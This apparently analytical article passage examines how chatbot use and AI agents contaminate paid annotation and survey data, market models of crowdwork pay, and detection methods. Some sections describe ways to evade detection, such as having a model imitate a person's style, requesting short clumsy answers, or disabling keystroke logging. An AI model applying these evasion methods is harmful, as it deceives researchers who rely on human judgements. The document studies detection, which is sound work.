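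Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They used five tests, including typing patterns, questions that agents answer suspiciously well, and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. They also gave the survey to 211 people in person, of whom 2.4% failed at least one test. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% among Mechanical Turk workers.

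The correction formula from the 2023 studies implies that 3.7% of the Prolific respondents and 39.5% of the Mechanical Turk respondents were agents, assuming that the tests catch every agent and that honest people fail as rarely online as in person. But honest people probably fail more often online because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, someone at home may look up an answer or paste text, which can trigger the same tests. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) nevertheless treats 6–41% as a measure of how far AI has penetrated the platforms.

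Agents that evade the tests would make the estimate too low, but they seem unlikely to be common. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that evaded them, but running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) found still fewer agents. Among 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, it detected automated responses at rates of 11–16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else. Most of these looked like the work of old-fashioned scripts, which answer badly, rather than modern AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study, employs two of its authors and has not let outsiders examine the detection tool. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, which probably lowered the rates.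 Still, Zhang and colleagues, with their own tests, also found Prolific the cleanest platform and Mechanical Turk the worst.

### Choosing an answer instead of writing one

Most of these measurements come from writing tasks. The 2023 studies used summaries, and the keystroke studies needed typed answers. An annotator who pastes a comparison into a chatbot, reads "B is better" and clicks B pastes nothing into the answer box, so a low rate of pasting is weak evidence of how often annotators use AI to choose preference labels.

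Sehgal and colleagues could tell when workers got help with clicked answers, because the chat history contained the question and ChatGPT's reply. About 53% of the assisted submissions, or 0.5% of all submissions, included help with a rating or another answer chosen from a limited set. Slightly more included help with free text, and some included both. Workers probably still turn to AI more readily for writing, since almost every survey has questions to click and fewer ask for paragraphs.

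Over half of the assisted submissions included help with something personal or subjective, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. Annotation falls into this group, but the researchers don't report a separate rate for it or say how many annotation tasks workers completed without AI, so nobody can calculate a rate for preference labels from these results.

Xu and Malkin found a hint that people who use AI to write their survey answers may not use it for multiple-choice questions. One multiple-choice question in their survey checked whether participants had read an explanation. All three chatbots the researchers tried got it right, as did 91% of ordinary participants, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did. Many of them had probably pasted in their written answers and then clicked through the choices without reading. If such people were paid for preference labels, they would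 choose carelessly themselves rather than copy a chatbot's choices.

Comparing two long chatbot answers takes more work than ticking a box in a survey, which makes copying more attractive. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common in longer and better-paid submissions, and commercial annotation is often both. But vendors may check identities, monitor workers' screens and dismiss people for using AI. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, rates text-heavy tasks as the most vulnerable and supervised or identity-checked work as less so. A contractor who compares long answers under monitoring software fits both descriptions. The 0.5% from general studies is probably too low for unsupervised comparisons of long answers, but it is hard to say whether it is also too low for supervised ones.

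### Contractors on commercial projects

The evidence from inside commercial training projects comes from leaked documents and interviews. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. These projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to one internal document. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and showed Cox a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

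The documents include instructions for reviewers, who must not use AI, not even Grammarly or a translation tool. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue, and must not tell annotators what made them suspicious, because that would help annotators hide their AI use. The signs they look for include repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very quick work. Most of these signs appear only in writing, so an annotator who copied a chatbot's choice between two answers and waited a few minutes before clicking would show none of them.

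Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. It did not say in its statement how many people it has removed.

Even an exact count of dismissals would not give the rate of AI use. Suppose a vendor dismisses 200 of its 10,000 contractors for using AI. If its reviewers never accuse an honest person and catch four out of five AI users, then 250 contractors used AI, or 2.5%. If they catch only one in ten, the figure is 2,000, or 20%. If half the people they dismiss are innocent, both figures fall by half. A vendor that improves its checks will dismiss more people even if AI use stays the same. And since a few people may submit most of the AI-generated labels, the share of contractors who use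 AI is a poor guide to the share of labels that come from AI.

Buyers may catch few cases of prohibited AI use. In the Prolific records, Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 AI-assisted submissions that buyers had either approved or rejected, on tasks whose instructions visibly prohibited AI. The buyers had approved and paid for all 60, so counting rejections would have found no violations. Commercial reviewers probably catch more, but nobody has published how many more.

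Interviews probably make AI use look more common than it is, because people who contact a journalist about cheating have usually seen some, while contractors on projects without any have nothing to report. A count of confirmed dismissals would probably be too low.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. This is the article's only first-hand account of dishonest comparisons, and it does not involve using a chatbot.

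An older case is that of Scale AI, a large vendor that worked for Google. Landymore summarises an investigation by the magazine Inc. in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Inc. obtained internal documents about a project called Bulba Experts, which was supposed to employ specialists to train Google's AI. According to the documents, contributors flooded the project with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The term covered gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Managers advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a type of detection tool that the OpenAI project's documents forbid as unreliable.

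Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid, and that some who were caught disguised their location to return. A former manager said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients required, and that Scale AI once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. These accounts suggest a serious failure of vetting, but they don't show how often contributors used AI. The 800 spammers can't be converted into a rate without a total number of contributors, and "spam" includes both copied work and gibberish that people can produce without AI.

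Scale AI said the story contained many inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. The documents cannot show whether those safeguards worked, because they record only the spam that supervisors noticed. Any spam the supervisors missed would have gone to Google.

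## Whether the annotation market behaves as the lemons model predicts

### Mechanical Turk before chatbots

Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University's business school, argued in 2010 that Mechanical Turk, a platform for paid online work, was a lemons market. Giberson's *An Example of Ways Poorly Constructed Markets Can Fail* summarises Ipeirotis's argument that workers had no reputation buyers could rely on, so pay reflected average effort and was too low to keep good workers.

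Mechanical Turk scored each worker by the share of their finished tasks that buyers had accepted. But Ipeirotis (2011) pointed out in *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* that a new buyer could not see whom a worker had worked for or what other buyers paid them. Effective pay of $1 an hour or less was not unusual.

Ipeirotis calculated how far such pay could fall below the value of good work. If a task has a right answer and the buyer takes a majority vote, 13 workers who are each right 80% of the time will together be right 99% of the time. One worker who is right 99% of the time can replace all 13, so if the others earn $1 an hour, that worker is worth $13 an hour.

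Ipeirotis did not expect the market to collapse, however. A buyer who has used the platform for years knows who the good workers are. Such a buyer can pay a worker who is 99% accurate $4 an hour and still save about 70% compared with hiring 13 workers who are 80% accurate. The better worker stays because no other buyer knows to offer more. Ipeirotis called these jobs "golden cages". A new buyer who offers $4 also attracts the 80% workers, can't tell the two groups apart, and has to hire 13 people at a total of $52 an hour.

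The wages are invented, and the voting arithmetic assumes that workers make mistakes independently. Workers who copy from the same chatbot share its mistakes, so hiring more of them no longer makes up for poor quality. Knowing which workers are careful is therefore probably worth more now than in 2011.

### Market power as a rival explanation

Kingsley, Gray and Suri (2015), in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, blamed Mechanical Turk's problems on the power of buyers. They had already been considering the lemons argument in 2014, when they subtitled their draft *Monopsony and the Crowd* "Labor for Lemons?". Monopsony is a market in which a buyer faces so little competition that it can hold down the price.

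On 8 August 2014, 10% of buyers accounted for 98–99% of the tasks on offer. Buyers set the pay in advance, at the same rate for every worker, and could reject finished work without giving a reason. The site showed workers nothing about a buyer's payment record. Kingsley and her colleagues drew on 317 survey responses and 48 interviews, in which workers described relying on Turkopticon, a browser add-on for rating buyers. The researchers also posted a task asking workers to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the job. Almost half of the 4,856 responses came from workers who had found the task through outside forums, which suggests that the site was not giving workers the information they needed.

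From this they argued that workers often ended up in jobs that did not suit them, and that buyers had no good way to offer higher pay to better workers. Poor matching might explain why earlier experiments found that higher pay did not improve the work. Their data are good evidence that a few buyers dominated the platform and that workers were badly informed. They relied on economic theory to link these problems to quality, because they had no similar platform without them for comparison. They also acknowledged that they could not show buyers paid less than the work was worth.

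Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, provide stronger evidence of buyers' power. They analysed a large set of Mechanical Turk tasks and reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random. By both methods, the elasticity of labour supply to a single buyer was about 0.1, which means that a buyer who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the labour on offer. In the standard theory of monopsony, a buyer who exploited this fully would pay

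wage / value of the work = 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

Pay could therefore be very low even if every worker were careful. The result also raises a doubt about the lemons model, which depends on good workers leaving when pay drops. But an elasticity for one buyer's tasks doesn't show whether people leave a whole platform over several years, or whether the careful ones leave first.

Workers also faced a lemons problem, since a dishonest buyer could keep their work and refuse to pay. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2018), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, created 36 buyer accounts and gave them good ratings, bad ratings or none on Turkopticon. The accounts with good ratings recruited workers about twice as fast as those with bad ratings, with no loss of quality. In a second experiment, a research assistant who did not know the ratings did jobs for other buyers. Good and bad buyers promised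 about the same pay, but the good ones paid 40% more in practice because their tasks took less time and they rejected less work. Some careful workers may therefore have left Mechanical Turk because buyers cheated them, rather than because careless workers lowered the price.

In both the lemons and market-power explanations, good and bad work earn the same rate of pay. What careful workers lose as a result goes to careless workers in the lemons model and to buyers in the market-power explanation.

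### Does higher pay attract better workers?

Adverse selection damages quality only if the people who refuse low pay do better work than those who accept it. Hassairi (2016), in *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages*, tried to test this separately from the effect of pay on effort. Over six days, about 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers who didn't know they were in an experiment marked pictures as suitable or unsuitable for a general audience. Each task had five pictures, and its quality score was the number of marks that matched the researchers' own.

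The experiment offered each worker a new random rate every day, between $0.05 and $0.50 a task. Differences in quality between high-paid and low-paid days show the effect of pay on effort. To measure selection, Hassairi used the lowest rate each worker accepted, on the theory that people with a higher minimum are more able.

In Hassairi's preferred model, raising pay from $0.05 to $0.50 improved the score by about 0.09 of a picture out of five. A worker whose lowest accepted rate was $0.50 scored about 0.36 of a picture higher than one who had accepted $0.05. Selection therefore mattered about four times as much as effort, though both effects were small. (Hassairi's own summary gives a ratio of 2.1, which comes from a different version of the model.)

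However, the measure of selection is weak because workers took part on fewer than two days on average, so for many of them the lowest accepted rate was the rate they happened to draw. The measure of quality is also flawed, because someone who marked everything "suitable" without looking would get full marks on a page with no unpleasant pictures. When Hassairi averaged the results by worker or by day, higher pay had no effect on quality or made it worse, while the selection effect stayed positive. On workers' first tasks, neither effect was statistically significant. The experiment gives some support to the idea that low pay drives away better workers, but very little to the idea that higher pay makes the same people try harder.

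Pay seemed to have more effect on people who went on to do many more tasks, perhaps because they had more to lose. If so, a vendor that cancels projects without warning gets less effort for its money.

Hassairi also discusses an experiment by Guiteras and Jack in rural Malawi, which found the opposite selection. People who held out for higher pay did worse work, possibly because the men among them had better-paid options that used different skills. The same could happen in annotation. A lawyer with a well-paid alternative is probably better than most people at writing a legal rubric, but may be no better at judging whether a chatbot sounds friendly. Losing the annotators with the best alternatives would then harm some kinds of work much more than others.

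### Pay in 2025 and 2026

The lemons model predicts that pay will drop towards the value of a copied label. It hasn't done so at the top of the market, where the median advertised rate is $50 an hour and rates for attorneys reach $400. The model predicts the largest falls for the work that is hardest to check, and legal judgement is among the hardest. But these rates come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether pay would have been higher without copying.

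Advertised rates also overstate what people take home. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a Mercor financial document reported by The Information and summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two-thirds of that went to contractors, or nearly $16 million a week. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to Phoenix (凤凰网), which would give them an average of about $525 each, or ten to eleven hours' work at $50 an hour. The revenue and headcount figures cover different months, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that many contractors have far less than full-time work.

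Most of the evidence on generalists, whose work requires no professional training, is about working conditions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, describes low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for work and sudden loss of access to it. Weak bargaining power explains these conditions at least as well as a lemons problem does, and Mechanical Turk workers were already earning very little a decade before ChatGPT. Evidence for the prediction would have to show that generalist pay has fallen since chatbots arrived, and by more than the automation of easy tasks can explain.

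The model also predicts that annotators with the best alternatives will leave first. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the better-paid tier includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who annotate on the side. Many of them have poor alternatives for reasons unrelated to annotation. A weak job market could keep careful people in annotation even if copying lowered their pay, so the presence of skilled annotators doesn't rule out a lemons problem.

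### Vendors that grew and vendors that shrank

If buyers were giving up on human labels, vendors as a group should be shrinking, but one of them, Mercor, is growing quickly. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 exceeded that for all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop AI models. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the revenue figures are consistent with his claim. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also hopes to sell to Chinese developers.

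This is good evidence against a general collapse in demand, but much weaker evidence that annotators label carefully, because buyers who underestimated copying would also keep paying.

Scale AI's data business has had a much harder time. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion and hired its founder. Within days OpenAI confirmed it was ending its work with Scale (Fortune, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025). A month later Scale cut 200 employees and 500 contractors, and its chief executive said it had expanded too quickly (Tom's Hardware, *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*). By July 2026 the company was turning to business software, which it expected to overtake its data business within 18 months (Dina, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, 2026). In December it cut dozens more jobs from the team that serves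 leading AI developers, though it said it was still investing in that work.

The timing suggests that Meta's deal with Scale explains most of the client departures more simply than a lemons market does. Several of the clients who paused their work after the deal were Meta's competitors (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*), and they had good reason not to share their training plans with a company that Meta half owned. A lemons reading is still possible because Scale had well-documented trouble with spam, and buyers may have left after learning that the labels were bad.

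OpenAI's case is less clear, because its spokesperson said that a need for more specialised data had already led it to start reducing its use of Scale before the deal. Poor labels may also have played a part, since companies rarely criticise a supplier's quality in public. But OpenAI was looking for other vendors, which a buyer would not do if it thought that no vendor could supply careful work. Reputation is supposed to protect quality in this way, by leading buyers to replace bad suppliers with better ones.

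Mercor has lost a large customer too. Meta suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March 2026. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also reports the loss. Again, the known reason is unrelated to label quality.

There is little evidence that buyers are replacing vendors with their own staff or with AI feedback. Faisal writes that the biggest developers are doing more of their data work in-house, but gives no figures. Mercor expects AI developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, mainly because it hopes to sell much more to other kinds of business. It has also bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated software environments where models learn by attempting tasks, which reduces the need for people to rate their answers.

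If developers are buying fewer simple ratings, the cause may be something other than copying. According to Phoenix, more than a year ago the industry began to worry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. Developers then began paying professionals to write rubrics. That change would reduce demand for generalists and raise demand for specialists even if every annotator were honest.

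### A cheap pool and a vetted pool

The market of 2026 looks more like the split that Ipeirotis described than like a collapse, with a vetted, better-paid group alongside an open pool where anyone can sign up. Mechanical Turk had a small version of this split in 2011, when buyers could pay 20% more to use only workers whom Amazon had designated as "Masters". Amazon put the average accuracy of these workers at 99%, against 90% for the broader group. With majority voting, it takes five workers at 90% to match one at 99%, so Ipeirotis thought the Masters were badly underpaid, even though Amazon had separated them from the other workers.

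The gap between a generalist's pay and a lawyer's is weaker evidence of the same thing, because the two usually do different jobs. A lawyer would earn more than a generalist even if buyers could see the quality of every label. The lemons model implies a pay gap between vetted and unvetted people who do the same task. Vendors do give ordinary tasks to vetted people. After Mercor cancelled Katya's rubric project, it offered her work rating chatbot conversations. She had to judge whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone, which takes no professional qualification.

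Vetting can also make the open pool worse. In the running example, 80 careful annotators and 20 copiers can share a market at $1.24 a label. Suppose a vendor identifies 50 of the careful ones and hires them away. Copiers are now 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%, so the price in the open pool falls to $0.98, which no longer covers the time of the 30 careful annotators still there. The open pool collapses, though the market as a whole does not, and buyers who can't afford the vendor, such as many academic researchers, are left with copied labels.

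Mechanical Turk's closure in September 2026 is weak evidence for this pattern. The platform had by far the highest measured rates of AI use, but a company can close a platform for many reasons, and Mechanical Turk had survived for 16 years after Ipeirotis called it a market for lemons. If he was right, a lemons market can last a long time at low pay and low quality.

The reported dismissals on OpenAI's projects suggest that the vetted pool has the problem too. Whether buyers get careful work for their money depends on what vendors do after hiring.

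Vendors' profits do not settle this either. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030. A vendor that reliably finds careful annotators can charge extra for that skill, like Akerlof's merchants. But a vendor can also widen its margin by paying less to annotators who have few other options, or by persuading buyers that its vetting works better than it does.

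## Detecting AI-generated work

How easily a vendor or buyer can detect AI-generated work depends mostly on what the annotator submits. Software can now cheaply and accurately recognise a long critique written by a chatbot, unless the annotator has disguised it. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot made a bare choice between answer A and answer B.

### Text classifiers

In 2023, researchers used text classifiers to estimate AI use in medical summaries. Such classifiers can mistake human writing for AI writing (false positives) or miss AI-written text (false negatives). Jabarian and Imas (2025) say in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that anyone choosing a classifier must consider both errors. Requiring more certainty before labeling text as AI-written lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

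Detectors now rarely miss text written entirely by an AI or flag text written entirely by a person. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on 36,427 documents, including essays, reviews, news and fiction. Pangram 4.1, a commercial classifier, caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human documents in English. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a written request to judge each text, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one person's text. One of the twelve authors works for Pangram's maker, but the results hardly favour the company, since general-purpose models did as well and some cost much less. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate and costs roughly 3 cents a document, compared with 38 cents for Pangram.

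In the running example, a copied label is worth $1.30 less than a careful one, so a 3-cent check that is nearly always right pays for itself under Cao's rule. A rubric that takes several hours to write is worth far more than any label in that example. So for long written work, one condition for a lemons problem has largely disappeared, at least where annotators paste a chatbot's answer without disguising it.

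False accusations matter more when copying is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 critiques come from an AI and a classifier catches nearly all of them. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it wrongly flags about one human critique. With a rate of 4%, it wrongly flags 396, and about four out of five flags are wrong. If the vendor refuses to pay for flagged work, a careful annotator in the running example loses an average of 4% of the $1.50 price, and the average gain per label falls from $0.50 to $0.44. A classifier with a high false positive rate therefore pushes careful annotators out of the market in the same way copiers do.

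Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial classifiers on 495 passages of about 500 words that established authors wrote before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-generated, while Originality.ai flagged 4% overall and 10% of the fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that AI models had written from a short, plain request.

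AI detectors did much worse when models imitated a specific writer. Epoch AI gave each model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the three detectors missed 24% to 29%. An annotator who has done a few weeks of honest work already has enough writing samples for a model to imitate, and a critique of a technical answer probably reads more like scientific writing than like fiction. Pangram has since released a new version, which may do better.

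Companies' accuracy claims are a poor guide to these harder cases. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists several, including 99.98% for Pangram and 99.76% for GPTZero. If both were that accurate on ordinary text, they would almost never disagree. But when *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles that an older version of Pangram had already classified, the two disagreed on 118. In 108 of those cases, Pangram labeled the article AI-generated and GPTZero labeled it human-written. Nobody knows whether a person or an AI wrote the articles, so the comparison can't show which classifier was wrong.

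### Mixed work and short comments

Annotators can also use AI for part of a task. Some form their own opinion and have a chatbot write it up. Others take the chatbot's opinion and put it in their own words, which harms the buyer more because the buyer was paying for the annotator's opinion.

Desai and colleagues tested both. When a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or edited the prose, the best models identified the prose as AI-written about 80% of the time. Part of the difficulty is deciding what should count as AI-written. One of their datasets includes texts in which the AI changed only about 2% of the words, and a buyer might not care about such small edits.

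For the reverse case, the researchers used stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of the stories, Claude Opus 5.5 in only 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. A critique of a chatbot's answer gives a detector much less evidence than a story with a plot, so a buyer should not expect a 98% detection rate for critiques.

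Some classifiers return a verdict of "mixed" for work that looks partly AI-written. Treating these verdicts as proof of cheating is risky. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted both "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as positives.

Length is also a problem. The documents in Desai and colleagues' test averaged 751 words, while an annotator's reason for choosing answer A may be only two sentences long. Jabarian and Imas included passages of under 50 words, which Chicago Booth, their business school, describes as harder to judge because they give a classifier less to analyse. According to The Decoder, Pangram's error rates generally stayed below 1% even on short texts, but GPTZero and Originality.ai struggled with very short ones. The study's only open-source classifier was useless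 for this purpose because it attributed up to 78% of human text to AI, according to BFI's research summary, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

The lowest false positive rates also apply only to English. Desai and colleagues left other languages out of that calculation because they suspected that some of the supposedly human texts were machine translations. Annotators who work in other languages may therefore be wrongly flagged more often.

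### Typing and pasting records

A task page can record how a worker enters text as well as the text itself. An earlier version of *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla et al., 2025) lists the usual measurements: the time between key presses, how long each key is held, backspace use, pointer movement, and when the person switches to another window. Someone composing a critique pauses and makes corrections, whereas a pasted critique appears all at once. Very even typing suggests that a program is entering the text.

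These records can help detect AI use in text of any length, and they sometimes provide clear evidence of it. Xu and Malkin saw one participant paste an answer containing "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's interface, then delete those words before submitting.

Researchers rarely know which participants used AI, so it is hard to say how often such records mislead. Xu and Malkin tried to find out by randomly telling 88 student volunteers to use a chatbot or to avoid one. The students, who were supervised, behaved too differently from online participants to be much help. For the main study, the researchers therefore compared other clues with a list of 46 participants, out of 199, whom they suspected of using AI based on pasting and confessions. The list may be wrong about some participants, and a clue that matches it may be wrong about the same ones.

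Even by that standard, most of the other clues were weak. Frequent switching between windows sorted participants correctly 79.9% of the time, only slightly better than the 77% achieved by calling everybody honest. Suspected AI users made about as many mouse clicks as the other participants. They took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result doesn't support the practice of reviewers on OpenAI's projects, who treat very quick work as a warning sign.

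Annotators can also interfere with the recording. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 13.7% of the responses had no keystroke data, probably because those participants had switched off the script that collected it. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that blocking makes chatbots less convenient to use but also removes one of the best signs that someone has used one. The earlier version of Rilla and colleagues' paper suggests a partial remedy, logging attempts to paste even when the page blocks them.

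AI agents leave different traces. Xu and Malkin tried three commercial agents in February 2026. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, while Claude's entered text without the keyboard events that a person's typing produces. A buyer can check for either sign, though an agent's developer could presumably remove it.

Some vendors require annotators to install monitoring software, which can detect more than a web page can and may reveal a chatbot open in another window. But it won't detect an annotator who photographs both answers with a phone and asks a chatbot which is better.

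### Human reviewers

People with enough practice can be good at recognising AI text. eSchool News (2025) describes a study that compared five automated detectors with five people experienced in both using chatbots and analysing language. Only one detector, Pangram, beat all five people, at 99.3%. People without that experience do much worse, and Xu and Malkin cite research in which readers scored only slightly better than chance.

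Xu and Malkin also had two researchers rate how likely each participant was to have used AI. The two agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Together they cleared 11 participants who had been flagged by pasting records or their own admissions, and suspected 6 others whom neither had flagged. They tended to suspect polished, detailed answers. Xu and Malkin think their success in detecting AI use mainly reflects how little effort current users put into hiding it. Asking the chatbot for a short, slightly clumsy answer would remove both clues.

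In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, only 44 of 100 researchers who had paid people for written answers said they had noticed AI-generated ones. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because experience helps people spot AI text or just because these researchers had run more studies. Nine of the 44 knew partly because workers had told them.

The contractors Cox interviewed seem much more suspicious. One said that people post examples in online discussions and ask whether they are AI-generated, and that the answer is usually yes. Nobody in those discussions can check the answer, so they may be very good at spotting AI-generated work or may be wrongly accusing careful colleagues.

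The ban on detection tools in OpenAI's project documents looks out of date for critiques of several hundred words, because the best classifiers now probably make fewer mistakes than most reviewers. The ban is easier to defend for two-sentence comments. The instruction to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue is sensible for both, since most of the clues are weak on their own.

### Attention checks

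An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will get right, such as an instruction to tick "disagree" on the third line. Researchers designed these checks to catch people who click without reading, so they rarely catch a chatbot, which reads every question. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), an AI respondent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. A buyer can still use them to find some careless annotators, including people who copy their written answers and click through the rest, but a pass is no longer evidence that a person did the work.

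Open-ended questions may be more revealing, because people and chatbots give different kinds of right answer. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants did so, and that group was more likely to choose a relative, a friend or a performer. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle".

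These differences are striking, but Xu and Malkin found them by looking through their own results, and many attentive people know the word "sphere". A buyer could reasonably use such answers to decide whose work to read more closely, but an annotator who knows about the trick can answer those questions without help.

Asking directly whether AI was used works surprisingly well on agents. Perplexity's agent reported using AI in 27 of the 28 surveys it completed, and Claude's did so in 34 of 35. A dishonest user could tell an agent to lie, although it might refuse.

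### Why agreement misleads

A choice between A and B contains no writing to check for signs of AI use. If a careful annotator and a chatbot both prefer A, their labels are identical. Any evidence has to come from a long series of an annotator's choices. The buyer can compare these with the known answers to golden questions, if it has any, or with other annotators' choices on the same tasks.

Comparing annotators with one another is inexpensive and works well enough when the bad ones choose at random, but it fails when many of them copy the same chatbot. Suppose the buyer selects a large group of comparisons on which one chatbot usually chooses A. Annotators who copy that chatbot answer A on 95% of them and B on the rest, because the chatbot's replies vary. Most people would prefer A on only 70% of these comparisons and B on the rest, and a careful annotator reports the majority's preference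 correctly 90% of the time.

Two careful annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. Two copyists both say A or both say B in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. A buyer who judges quality by agreement would therefore rate the copyists higher.

Careful annotators are safe from dismissal as long as there are enough of them. A careful annotator and a copyist agree only 64% of the time, so a copyist surrounded by careful annotators stands out for low agreement. But each additional copyist raises the other copyists' average agreement and lowers the careful annotators'. In this example, the two groups' averages are equal when copyists make up 40% of the annotators, and above that share the buyer would dismiss careful annotators first.

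The Dawid-Skene method, which statisticians have used since 1979, is a more sophisticated way of using agreement. It starts with a guess at the right answer to each task, such as the majority's answer, and uses that guess to estimate how often each annotator is wrong and in which direction. It then re-estimates the likely answers, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. No one has to supply any correct answers. However, the method treats annotators' mistakes as unrelated, and people who copy the same chatbot make the same mistakes. If there are enough of them, the method can label the chatbot's answers as correct and count careful annotators' disagreements as errors.

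### Paying people to predict each other

Economists have long looked for ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, an annotator's pay depends on how well their answer predicts that of another randomly chosen annotator. The main result, summarised in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), is that if everyone starts with the same expectations and the others are honest, each person earns most by being honest too, even if nobody ever learns the correct answer.

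However, honesty is only one of the stable outcomes. If everybody gives the same uninformative answer, they predict one another perfectly and may earn at least as much as they would by answering honestly. Before chatbots, annotators would have had to agree on such a scheme, which is difficult for strangers who never meet. Now they can coordinate unintentionally by asking the same chatbot.

### Agreement beyond what the chatbot predicts

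Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, try to fix this by giving annotators credit only for agreement that chatbot use can't explain. (They are a different group from the researchers who looked for AI agents on seven platforms.) The buyer first has an AI answer the same tasks, then groups the tasks by its answers, so comparisons on which the AI preferred A go into one group and those on which it preferred B go into another.

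Within a group, the method compares an annotator with a randomly chosen peer twice. The annotator gains a point if the two gave the same answer to the same task. The annotator loses a point if their answer to that task matches the peer's answer to a different task in the group. Averaged over many draws, this gives

score = chance of agreeing on the same task − chance of agreeing across different tasks

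The final score is an average over the groups, weighted by how common each of the AI's answers is.

The subtraction removes agreement that has nothing to do with the particular task. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, only 5% of messages are toxic. Two people who mark everything "not toxic" agree every time, but they would agree just as often if one of them were looking at a different message, so they score zero. Sorting the tasks by the AI's answer applies the same idea to people who copy that answer.

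In the example above, the AI preferred A on every task, so each copyist says A 95% of the time on any task. Two copyists therefore agree 90.5% of the time whether their answers are to the same task or to different ones, which gives them a score of 0.

Careful annotators base their answers on the task. Each says A on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of tasks, so two of them answering different tasks agree 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of the time. On the same task they agree 82% of the time, so their score is 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27.

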